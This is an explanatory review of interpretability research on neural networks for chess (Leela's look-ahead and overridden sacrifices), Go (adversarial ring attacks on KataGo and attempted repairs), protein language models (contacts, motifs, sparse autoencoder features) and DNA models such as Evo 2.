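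The second test examined how information about the third move reaches the first. One attention head in layer 12 often transfers information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. A single number controls this transfer, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. When Jenner and colleagues set it to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 numbers in the same head to zero had a much smaller effect. The researchers also identified heads that follow how particular pieces move, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suggest that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after a future move.

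Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time.

These results show that Leela's choice can depend on information about a later move, but not that the network examines possible moves one by one, as a search does. It might instead recognise a familiar combination of sacrifice and checkmate and represent its later moves as part of the pattern. The puzzle selection also favoured positions in which the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. This happened in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker when the squares differed.

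*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Patching the destination of the fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, but the effect's size varied widely. Probes detected the seventh move's destination with low accuracy, though more accurately than in a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of what the network considers.

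Cruz also used 609 puzzles to study how Leela handles alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, so it seems to represent more than one possible continuation. But the attention head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the first piece. When each of the three moves went to a different square, patching any single head had little effect. This suggests that Leela has several mechanisms for different kinds of position rather than one general procedure.

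### Solutions found and then overridden

Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela can calculate a winning move and still not choose it. They adapted the logit lens, a method that shows what a network would output if its computation stopped early. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passed the activations to the network's normal output stage. Unlike a probe, this method adds no newly trained weights that could learn the answer.

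The intermediate answers became better with depth. In a tournament between the different versions, the one that stopped after layer 11 had a rating of 1117, and stopping after layer 13 gave 1670. The full network reached 2268. (The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the last but one.)

In many puzzles, however, the correct move was the top choice in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one of them, Black can capture a piece on f1 with the queen, giving check. White takes the queen, and Black's next move is checkmate. Every other move loses, and Stockfish, a leading chess engine, puts even the best of them more than four pawns behind. The table shows the probability of several moves at different points in the network:

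| Black's move | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (correct) | 0% | 46% | 66% | 60% | 88% | 31% | 6% |
| Queen takes h2 | 1% | 24% | 24% | 23% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Queen takes g3 | 1% | 15% | 5% | 6% | 2% | 11% | 0% |
| Queen to c8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 37% |
| Queen to d7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 7% | 25% |
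| Rook to d7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 13% |

Before the first layer, when the network has not yet combined information from different squares, the most probable move is a rook move to d2, at 41%. The correct move becomes the most probable in layer 0, but this is weak evidence of calculation. Four queen captures share 98% of the probability there, so a simple preference for captures could explain the result. In layer 12, the correct move rises to 88% and the other captures almost disappear. This layer also contains the attention head that carries information back from the third move.

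In layer 13, the probability of the correct move falls to 31% as quieter moves become more likely. In the output it is only 6%, while the three quiet moves in the table total 75%. Yet when the researchers gave the network the position after the correct move, its value output gave Black a 99.8% chance of winning. For the position after the queen moves to c8, it gave Black only 0.3%.

To study this more widely, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. They kept a puzzle only if the full network, once given the correct first move, assigned a probability above 50% to each of the player's later moves in the solution. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead of the solution. In 97% of them, the value output was higher for the position after the correct move than after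 the move the network chose.

The network could have found the correct move by luck in some of these puzzles, since the move only had to lead in one of many layers. But in 63.4% of all these puzzles, the correct move still led after the last attention step and lost its place only in the final part of the last layer. All three of Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the destination of the third move still had a large effect, and a probe could identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the example above, setting the same single number in layer 12 to zero reduced the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network's calculation therefore still contributed to its output, even though another move ranked higher.

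### A late preference for safety

The quiet replacements suggested that the later layers favoured safe moves. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used scores from an older version of Stockfish for properties such as king safety and threats by the opponent. For each property $c$ and layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s'_m)-c(s)\bigr]$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at that layer, $s$ is the current position and $s'_m$ is the position after the move. This is the average change in the property if a player chose moves according to that layer's probabilities. In the early and middle layers, the probabilities favoured making threats and exposing the opponent's king. In the later layers, they gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

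To test whether this shift caused the errors, the researchers used ordinary positions instead of puzzles to find the direction in layer 13's activations that most increased the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations the opposite way. This made the network choose the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. Pushing the activations in random directions had much less effect.

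The preference for safety therefore seems to cause many of the errors, but the intervention did more than restore solutions the network had already found. It also let the network solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward sacrifices and direct attacks, so making the network more aggressive could help even when there is no hidden solution to restore. The intervention also doesn't show how the network implements the preference.

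Sandmann and colleagues tested whether Leela's training had taught it to choose the quiet moves. They ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The policy would therefore have learned to play the solutions if these positions had appeared in training. They were probably absent, so the network applied a heuristic that works well in ordinary games. Search can correct the mistake because it examines the position after the sacrifice, where the value output is usually right, but the wrong policy slows the correction by directing the first visits to other moves.

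The last layer improves the network's play overall, raising its tournament rating by about 600 points. Other Leela networks also lose solutions, but the researchers tested the cause in only one network.

### A strategy that beats a superhuman Go program

Enough search usually corrects Leela's mistake, but a weakness in Go programs persists even when they search far longer than they need to beat professionals.

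In Go, two players place stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by filling every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, usually because it surrounds two separate empty spaces. Judging which groups are alive is a basic skill in Go.

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that learned through self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

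Their first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained with. After the researchers blocked this trick, a newly trained adversary found a different weakness. It builds a group in an area where KataGo is strong, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo fails to protect the ring in time and loses the whole ring and often the game.

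The researchers measured KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. Without search, the version they had patched lost all 1,048 games to the adversary. With 4,096 visits, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, the unpatched version lost more than 97% of its games. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million visits. More search probably helps less here than it does with Leela's forgotten puzzles because KataGo also evaluates the positions it reaches incorrectly until the capture is close.

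The adversary is otherwise a poor player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat it convincingly. The adversary was at a disadvantage in that game because it predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo. Human experts have learned the adversary's strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website's summary of the project, lists five other vulnerable programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

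### Attempts at repair

The attack looks easy to prevent, since a person can explain it to a beginner in a few minutes. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses against it.

The first came from KataGo's developers, who from December 2022 started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions containing these rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues continued training an adversary against the new networks, and this adversary found rings of other shapes that still worked. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

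For the next defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries nearly every time, provided it used a little search. It still lost to the final adversary and to one trained separately. The table shows how often ring attacks beat the different repaired networks:

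| Network under attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

Training the separate adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network it beat. But the repairs did make attacks harder. At high levels of search, attackers won less often against the repaired networks than against the original, and more search often helped the defender.

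The remaining defence used a different network design. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board through small overlapping patches, so it might have trouble following a group around a large ring. The researchers trained a transformer to play Go at a professional level, but ring attacks beat it too, so the convolutional design is unlikely to explain the weakness.

### What KataGo has learned about living groups

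The rule for capturing a ring is the same as for any other group. A player can follow the connected stones around the ring, count the empty points next to them, and see whether the opponent is about to fill the last one. If KataGo had learned a general version of this procedure, the size of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it would make little difference. But Tseng and colleagues found that a network could defend against one version of the attack and lose to another that human players find no harder.

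KataGo therefore seems to judge whether a group is alive using heuristics that work for the groups that usually occur in its games. A large group with plenty of surrounding stones is rarely in danger in those games, so a network can evaluate it well without tracing its connections. KataGo's training includes predicting which player will own each point at the end of the game, so a lack of practice in predicting which groups survive doesn't explain the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays against a copy of itself may rarely build or attack these rings, and when it does, both players share the same mistaken judgement. The Othello network trained on championship games had a similar limitation. It predicted expert play well, but its predictions failed after unusual moves.

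Tseng and colleagues go further and conclude that the networks fail to represent ring shapes at all. Lost games can't establish this, because a network might represent the ring but not use it when judging the group's safety, much as Leela can represent a winning sacrifice and choose another move. The games show that KataGo's concept of a living group matches a human expert's on most positions but doesn't extend to every shape covered by the rules. Training it on more examples has so far extended the concept to particular kinds of ring. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy, but new variants still succeeded.

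## Proteins: structure learned from sequences alone

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists write the chain as a sequence of letters, one for each of the 20 kinds of amino acid. Protein language models are neural networks that learn from millions of these sequences without any information about shape, yet researchers can use them to work out which parts of a protein touch after it folds. Researchers ask whether these networks have learned the physics of folding or only patterns that work for familiar proteins. The second case would resemble KataGo, a Go program that judges living groups well in ordinary games but fails on unusual rings of stones.

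### How sequences reveal contacts

Amino acids differ in size, electric charge and how strongly they avoid water. These properties determine how a protein chain folds, which can bring two amino acids that are far apart in the chain side by side, as a pair called a contact. If a mutation changes one of them, the two may no longer fit together, and the protein may work badly until a second mutation changes the other to match. Over millions of years, positions in contact therefore tend to change together. Biologists call this coevolution and can detect it by lining up versions of the same protein from many species.

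Here is an invented alignment of five positions from eight species:

| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | G | K | L | S | E |
| B | G | K | I | S | E |
| C | G | K | L | T | E |
| D | G | K | I | T | E |
| E | G | E | L | S | K |
| F | G | E | I | S | K |
| G | G | E | L | T | K |
| H | G | E | I | T | K |

The letter K stands for lysine, which has a positive charge, and E for glutamate, which has a negative one. Positions 2 and 5 are in contact. Opposite charges attract, so every species has K at one of these positions and E at the other, but the order varies. Positions 3 and 4 vary independently of the others, and position 1 never changes.

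### Filling in hidden amino acids

Most of the research described here uses ESM-2, a family of transformers from Meta that range from 8 million to 15 billion weights. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) describes the training procedure, which hides about 15% of the amino acids in each sequence and has the network predict them from the rest. For each hidden amino acid, the network gives a probability to each of the 20 kinds, and its error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the correct one.

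A network trained on the invented alignment can always predict position 1 without using any other position. At position 3, no other position helps, so the best it can do is give L and I a probability of 0.5 each, for an error of 0.69. At position 5, a network that ignores the rest of the sequence also has an error of 0.69, but one that uses position 2 can predict position 5 with certainty, reducing the error to zero. Training therefore favours a network that links positions 2 and 5, even though the data contain no contact labels.

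Real sequences are harder in two ways. ESM-2 receives one sequence at a time, not an alignment, so it has to store the links in its weights and determine which ones apply to each sequence. Positions can also vary together without touching. If position 2 touches position 5, and 5 touches 9, then 2 and 9 will tend to vary together. Older statistical methods, which biologists apply to an alignment of one protein family, correct for such indirect links.

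### Contacts in attention

The first evidence that these networks learn contacts came from their attention heads. For every pair of positions, a head computes how much information to pass from one to the other, and researchers can compare these numbers with a map of the protein's contacts. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) summarises two studies from 2021. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that 6 of the 480 heads in a network called ProtBERT-BFD carried most of the information about contacts. Rao and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicted contacts from the heads of ESM-1b, a predecessor of ESM-2. The model relied on about 102 of 660 heads, and about 53% of its highest-ranked predictions of contacts between distant parts of the chain were correct.

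Rao's team also found that simply averaging ten of the selected heads worked better than the fitted model. This is useful evidence because an average, unlike a probe, has no weights to fit. Researchers still need some known structures to choose the heads, but Thorstenson shows that ten proteins are enough.

### Changing one position at a time

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, developed a method that needs no known structures at all. They change one amino acid in a sequence and record how the network's predictions shift at every other position. They repeat this for every position and every possible replacement, which gives a large table:

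$$J_{i,a,j,b}=f_{j,b}(X^{i\to a})-f_{j,b}(X)$$

Here $X$ is the original sequence, $X^{i\to a}$ is the same sequence with amino acid $a$ at position $i$, and $f_{j,b}$ is the network's score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$, before it converts the scores to probabilities. After centring the table, the researchers combine the 400 values for each pair of positions into one number:

$$C_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}J_{i,a,j,b}^2}$$

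Some positions respond strongly to any change, so a final step subtracts the amount expected from each position's average response. The pairs with the highest remaining scores are the predicted contacts.

If position 2 of species A in the invented alignment changes from K to E, a network that has learned the link between positions 2 and 5 predicts K at position 5 instead of E. Its predictions for positions 1, 3 and 4 stay the same, so only the pair 2 and 5 gets a high score.

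Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,431 proteins of 200 to 600 amino acids. For each protein of length $L$, they took the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs of amino acids more than 24 positions apart and checked them against the experimental structure. With the 3-billion-weight version of ESM-2, 80% of these pairs were real contacts. The figure was 67% for a standard statistical method that used an alignment of each protein's relatives, and 87% for a small contact predictor that other researchers had trained on top of ESM-2 using known structures. Most of the contact information in that predictor's output must therefore already be in ESM-2.

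The 80% is probably too high for unfamiliar proteins. All of the proteins in the test had more than 1,000 known relatives, and ESM-2 could have trained on many of them. Thorstenson repeated the test, with a slightly different definition of a contact, on 29 proteins published after ESM-2's training data was collected. None of them had close relatives in a later version of the training database. Accuracy fell by 30 to 36 percentage points, both for this method and for averaged attention heads. Some of the drop may be because the new proteins were harder.

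### Motifs instead of physics

A network could predict contacts because it has learned how physical forces fold a chain, because it has stored a separate set of linked positions for each protein family, or because it has stored links between motifs, which are short stretches of sequence that occur in many families. Zhang and colleagues argue for the motif explanation.

The first argument against the idea that ESM-2 learned physics is that it does better on proteins with more relatives in its training data. The forces on a protein chain don't depend on how many similar chains exist, so a network that had learned to calculate them should do about equally well on proteins with few relatives as on those with many.

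They also tested structure predictors on shortened proteins, which cells sometimes produce by skipping part of a gene's instructions. If the missing piece is in the middle of a folded region, the remainder probably can't hold its shape. The researchers predicted the structures of 18 such proteins with ESMFold, which uses ESM-2; OmegaFold, which uses a different protein language model; and AlphaFold2, which uses alignments. One of the proteins was a version of human myoglobin that lacks two of its helices. All three programs gave the remaining part nearly the same shape as in the complete protein, with an average difference of about 1 ångström or less, which is shorter than the bond between two carbon atoms. This left exposed a patch of water-avoiding amino acids that the missing helices would have covered. The predictors made the same kind of error on many of the other proteins, often with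 high confidence. No experiments have determined the true shapes of these shortened proteins, so the argument relies on their being unlikely to fold as predicted.

To test whether ESM-2 relies on families or motifs, Zhang and colleagues hid a whole protein except for two stretches of 11 amino acids that touch each other. They then uncovered more of the sequence and checked when the predicted contact reappeared, this time using the trained contact predictor because it is faster. If ESM-2 has to recognise the family, amino acids from anywhere in the protein should help about equally. But uncovering the neighbours of the two stretches was 2.5 to 3 times as effective as uncovering the same number of amino acids at random.

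| Distance between the centres of the two stretches | Neighbours needed on each outer side to recover half of the pairs | Recovered pairs with a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| 15 positions | 16 | 82% |
| 50–100 positions | 22 | 76% |
| More than 100 positions | 30 | 64% |

The last column counts pairs for which uncovering one more amino acid on each side raised the recovery score by more than half its full range. In the starch-binding protein SusD, ESM-2 did not predict a contact between two helices with 13 neighbours uncovered on each side, but predicted it completely with 14. Such jumps suggest that the network detects a motif once enough of it is visible, then applies a stored link between that motif and another.

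A rough calculation shows why storing this information as motifs would be efficient. A protein of 256 amino acids has 32,640 pairs of positions, and each pair has 400 possible combinations of amino acids. Storing a number for every combination in 20,000 families would take about 261 billion numbers. If each position has only four contacts, each family has 512 pairs to store, and the total falls to about 4 billion. Motifs shared between families would reduce it further. For comparison, ESM-2 stops improving much at around 3 billion weights. The calculation can't show how the network stores anything, since a weight need not hold exactly one such number.

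Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ESM-2 may also represent whole folds. Their test shows that the model doesn't need the whole protein to predict a contact, but not whether it uses family information when available.

### Features that match biological annotations

To look for things other than contacts that a protein network might represent, Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2. This network has six layers and represents each amino acid with 320 activations per layer. After training on 5 million protein sequences, the autoencoders expressed each layer's activations as combinations of features from a dictionary of 10,240. (The study later appeared in *Nature Methods*; the figures here come from the preprint.)

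Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts label parts of proteins, such as binding sites. They counted a feature as active on an amino acid if it exceeded a threshold, then calculated two numbers. Precision, $p$, is the share of active amino acids that have the label. Recall, $r$, is normally the share of labelled amino acids on which the feature is active. The two combine into a single score:

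$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

Ordinary recall penalises features that are more specific than the labels. One feature is active on only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is part of an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. These domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so although the feature was never wrong in the test proteins, its recall was 0.011 and its $F_1$ score would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead used a generous rule that counts a whole domain as found if the feature is active on even one amino acid in it, which raises both recall and $F_1$ to 1.

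The researchers counted a match only if $F_1$ was above 0.5 both on the 25,000 proteins they used to find it and on another 25,000. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched an annotation, compared with 46 single neurons. The features covered up to 143 different annotations and the neurons up to 15.

The first comparison exaggerates the difference, since the dictionary has 32 times as many items as the layer has neurons. About 25% of features matched, compared with 14% of neurons. A large dictionary also has more chances to match each annotation. But size alone can't explain the result, because Simon and Zou trained equally large dictionaries on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. None of those features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds responded to particular amino acids.

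Some apparent errors were gaps in the database. One feature marks a position in the Nudix box, a short motif. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label, and a second database, InterPro, lists the motif for the remaining protein too. Another feature revealed a missing label for a peptidase domain in the same way. A third feature may mark where certain enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but nobody has yet confirmed those sites.

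Simon and Zou then intervened on three features that are active on every third amino acid in collagen-like proteins, where glycine recurs at that interval. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one visible glycine and a hidden amino acid three positions later. Increasing the features on the visible glycine made the network more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position, with a weaker effect at later repeats. Increasing features that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position where they were increased. The network therefore uses the periodic features to predict repeating glycines, at least for this simple pattern. Simon and Zou did not test whether increasing a binding-site feature would produce a working binding site.

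Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, also studied features that describe whole proteins. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, they expanded a representation of about 480 neurons into about 20,000 features. They then had Anthropic's model Claude compare the features with each protein's known family, function and location in the cell, and describe the features in words. Claude described one as "detecting proteins involved in transmembrane transport of ions or amino acids". The features most often corresponded to protein families and to certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

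### Objections to the feature studies

Both teams relied on what biologists already know, so a feature for an undiscovered pattern would look like a failure. Fewer than 20% of InterPLM's features across all layers had a Swiss-Prot label. Some catalogues are also very small. One standard database of short motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. The unlabelled features might represent new biology, or they might be mixtures of known concepts. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProtSAE* that individual sparse autoencoder features often combine several concepts.

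Simon and Zou had Claude describe 1,200 features, with or without matching Swiss-Prot labels, and then use each description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and it was similar whether or not a feature matched a label. But Claude also had the database's text about each protein, so the test still depended on existing knowledge.

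Laboratory measurements are a more independent check. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features with experiments that measure how badly individual mutations damage a protein. It reports that the more positions at which a mutation silenced a labelled feature, the more function the protein lost. The researchers had not used those measurements to find the features. The result supports the labelled features but doesn't show which unlabelled ones are meaningful.

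The blog post *Weird features in protein LLMs* raises the separate problem that a feature may reflect structure in the input rather than anything the network computes. The shuffled-weight test partly addresses this. Features for single amino acids still appeared after the weights were shuffled, so finding one is not evidence of learning. Features for binding sites and domains disappeared.

Sequence databases also contain many more proteins from some species than from others. A network may therefore assign an amino acid a high probability because it is common in well-studied organisms, not because it suits the protein. ESM-2's training database groups similar sequences together, which reduces the imbalance but probably doesn't remove it. Testing features on a second set of Swiss-Prot proteins doesn't rule out this bias, because both sets come from the same database and may contain close relatives.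 *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* also distinguishes predicting likely amino acids from working out how a set of proteins evolved from one another.

### From motifs to families

Later studies trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (Nainani, Reimer and colleagues) examines the sudden jumps in contact recovery that Zhang's team had found. In an enzyme called MetXA, uncovering two more amino acids raised the recovery score for a contact from 0.02 to 0.58. The researchers ran ESM-2 on the sequence before and after this change and used activation patching to find which features caused the difference. Keeping about 2,400 feature-position pairs, 0.022% of the total, preserved 70% of the higher score. They found a similarly small set in a second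 protein.

In the fourth layer, many of the features the researchers could interpret respond to short patterns. One is active two positions before an isoleucine, and it switched on only when they uncovered the isoleucine at position 133. In later layers, some features respond to whole domains or families, and these became less active when the researchers disabled the early features. ESM-2 therefore seems to use family information as well as motifs, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues had left open.

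In the eighth layer, disabling the features named after MetXA's own family removed about 10% of the part of the score that the layer's features could explain, while disabling features named after other families removed 38%. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the network compares the protein with related folds. The features might instead respond to something these families share, which labels based on the examples that activate them most would miss. The autoencoders also failed to capture some of the relevant activations, and both proteins were chosen because they showed clear jumps.

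In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) replaced part of the smallest ESM-2 with a transcoder, which is easier to interpret. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing its activations. Theirs could also use features from all earlier layers. They kept the original attention heads, so the transcoder replaces only the neurons.

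A probe on the original network identified protein families with an average $F_1$ of 0.92. The score fell to 0.82 with the substitute and to 0.73 with only the most important features (about 150 per family, or 0.8% of the total). The correlation between predicted mutation effects and laboratory measurements fell from 0.50 to 0.41 and then to 0.38.

One of these circuits recognises protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. A feature in the first layer responds to the amino acid arginine. It feeds a feature in the third layer that responds to histidine, arginine and aspartate in a row, a motif in the kinase's active site. Two features in the fifth layer mark the parts that hold ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate. Another circuit responds to a tryptophan that helps a bacterial protein bind antibodies. When the researchers replaced this tryptophan with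 glutamine, a mutation known to damage the protein, two features switched off and a third weakened.

They also amplified features in such circuits to design new versions of seven proteins, with up to five mutations each. These scored higher than versions with random mutations, but the scores came from another neural network, not from laboratory tests. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* has since extended the method to ProGen3, a network that generates proteins.

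### Charge and distance in structure predictors

ESM-2's training does not require it to calculate a protein's full shape. ESMFold calculates the shape by passing ESM-2's activations through 48 further blocks, trained on known structures, and then outputting coordinates. These blocks keep one set of activations for each amino acid and another for each pair of amino acids.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, measured what the extra blocks contribute. They tested whether a probe could rank a pair of amino acids in contact above a pair that was not. It did so 64% of the time using ESM-2's final activations, and 95% of the time when features from the extra blocks were added. The new features did not make it easier to predict whether an amino acid lies buried inside the protein. The 64% may understate what ESM-2 encodes about contacts, because the probe used activations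 for individual amino acids, whereas the earlier studies found the contacts in attention heads and in the network's responses to changes.

The same study traced how features influence one another and found that known biochemistry supported about 73% of these links. In one unsupported case, a feature for glycine and histidine contributed to a feature for disulfide bonds, which form only between cysteines. Such a link might be a statistical shortcut or the result of a misleading label.

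*Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that structure predictors use some real chemistry. In ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, the researchers copied activations between proteins that contained a helix and proteins that contained a hairpin, in which the chain doubles back on itself. Copying the activations for individual amino acids could change the predicted shape only when done in the early blocks. Copying the activations for pairs of amino acids worked from about the middle blocks onwards, where linear probes could also read the distances between amino acids.

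The researchers then found a direction in the early activations that separates positive from negative amino acids. When they shifted the activations for two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges, all three predictors became more likely to predict a hairpin in their place, as expected if the two sides attract each other. Shifting both sides of an existing hairpin towards the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms apart in ESMFold's prediction. Stronger shifts had larger effects.

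The researchers changed only the encoded charge, so the result reflects more than matching a sequence to a known protein. But it doesn't show that the predictors calculate forces. Opposite charges often face each other in the structures these networks learned from, so a learned association between charge and distance would produce the same result.

Tests on binding sites show how easily familiar patterns can outweigh chemistry. In 2025, Masters and colleagues altered proteins so that a drug molecule could no longer bind at its usual site, then used structure predictors to predict the molecule's position. The predictors often still placed it at that site. Like the shortened myoglobin, the altered proteins resembled ones in the predictors' training data. A predictor may respond to charge when the sequence leaves two shapes possible, yet still reproduce a familiar structure after a change that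 should make that structure impossible.

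## Genomes and single cells: which biology the models encode

A cell builds its proteins from instructions in its DNA, and its active genes determine which proteins it builds. Researchers have trained some neural networks on whole genomes and others on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Both develop features that match textbook biology. There is much less evidence that they learn which genes control which others, and ordinary measurements of cells may not contain enough information to determine this.

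### Features in Evo 2

DNA is a chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Evo 2, a network from the nonprofit Arc Institute, learned to predict each letter from the ones before it. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), its training data contained 9 trillion letters from all domains of life, from bacteria to animals. The network can use up to a million preceding letters for each prediction.

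In *Interpreting Evo 2*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of the version with 7 billion weights to find features. It concentrated on one late layer because the features there looked most interesting on first inspection. Some features mark the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that code for protein, and introns, the parts that cells cut out. Others mark the DNA that encodes helices and sheets in proteins, or viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome.

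Goodfire compared many of the features with existing annotations, using the same generous score that Simon and Zou had used for proteins. Its researchers also took the structure of one *E. coli* protein, as predicted by the neural network AlphaFold 3, and coloured it according to the helix and sheet features. The picture is striking, but it shows only one well-studied protein. Some amino acids are also more common in helices than in sheets, so the features might track which amino acids the DNA encodes rather than the shape they form.

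Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features across 100 bacterial genomes, ranked by how well they match known annotations. Many have very high scores, but these features are a selection of the best, so they don't show how well a typical one matches.

### Viral DNA in 80 genomes

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the feature for inserted viral DNA by running Evo 2 on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages (viral genomes inserted into a bacterium's genome during infection). The feature was active almost only on prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places.

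The researchers scored each method from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The single feature scored 0.636 after they smoothed its signal, a classifier they trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best specialised detection program scored about 0.79. The feature came close to the classifier even though the autoencoder had no prophage labels.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested several DNA models on an easier task, telling short pieces of viral DNA from bacterial DNA. When they shuffled the letters within each piece, scores fell to between 0 and 0.13, so the proportions of the four letters explain little of the models' success. Pretraining raised the score of a probe on one network, Nucleotide Transformer, from 0.583 with random weights to 0.951.

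Earlier studies found that DNA models do no better than untrained copies or simple supervised models on most benchmark tasks. Lindsey and colleagues argue that those benchmarks were too easy to reveal the benefit of pretraining. Their results support this for viral DNA but not necessarily for gene regulation, which most of the earlier benchmarks tested.

### Regulatory sites in DNA

Cells control many genes through transcription factors, proteins that bind to short patterns in DNA and raise or lower the activity of nearby genes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) looked for representations of these patterns in HyenaDNA-small-32k, a small network trained on the human genome. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's third layer and compared the features with binding sites on chromosome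 14 from JASPAR, a database of transcription factor patterns.

Some features matched the predicted binding sites of particular transcription factors with relatively high precision, but their recall varied. Others responded to a single DNA letter, such as C, which a probe could read directly from the input. The binding-site features are more interesting, but JASPAR predicts sites by comparing DNA with each factor's preferred pattern. A match shows that the network represents that pattern, not that it can tell whether the factor binds there in a living cell or how binding affects nearby genes.

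Models that generate DNA provide other evidence. *The DNA dialect*, a guide to the field, reports that two of these models, regLM and AIDO.DNA, learned part of the regulatory grammar of yeast. Researchers could use them to design sequences that make a gene more or less active. They can assess the designs by looking for known binding patterns or by predicting activity with another neural network, but both methods are less direct than a laboratory test.

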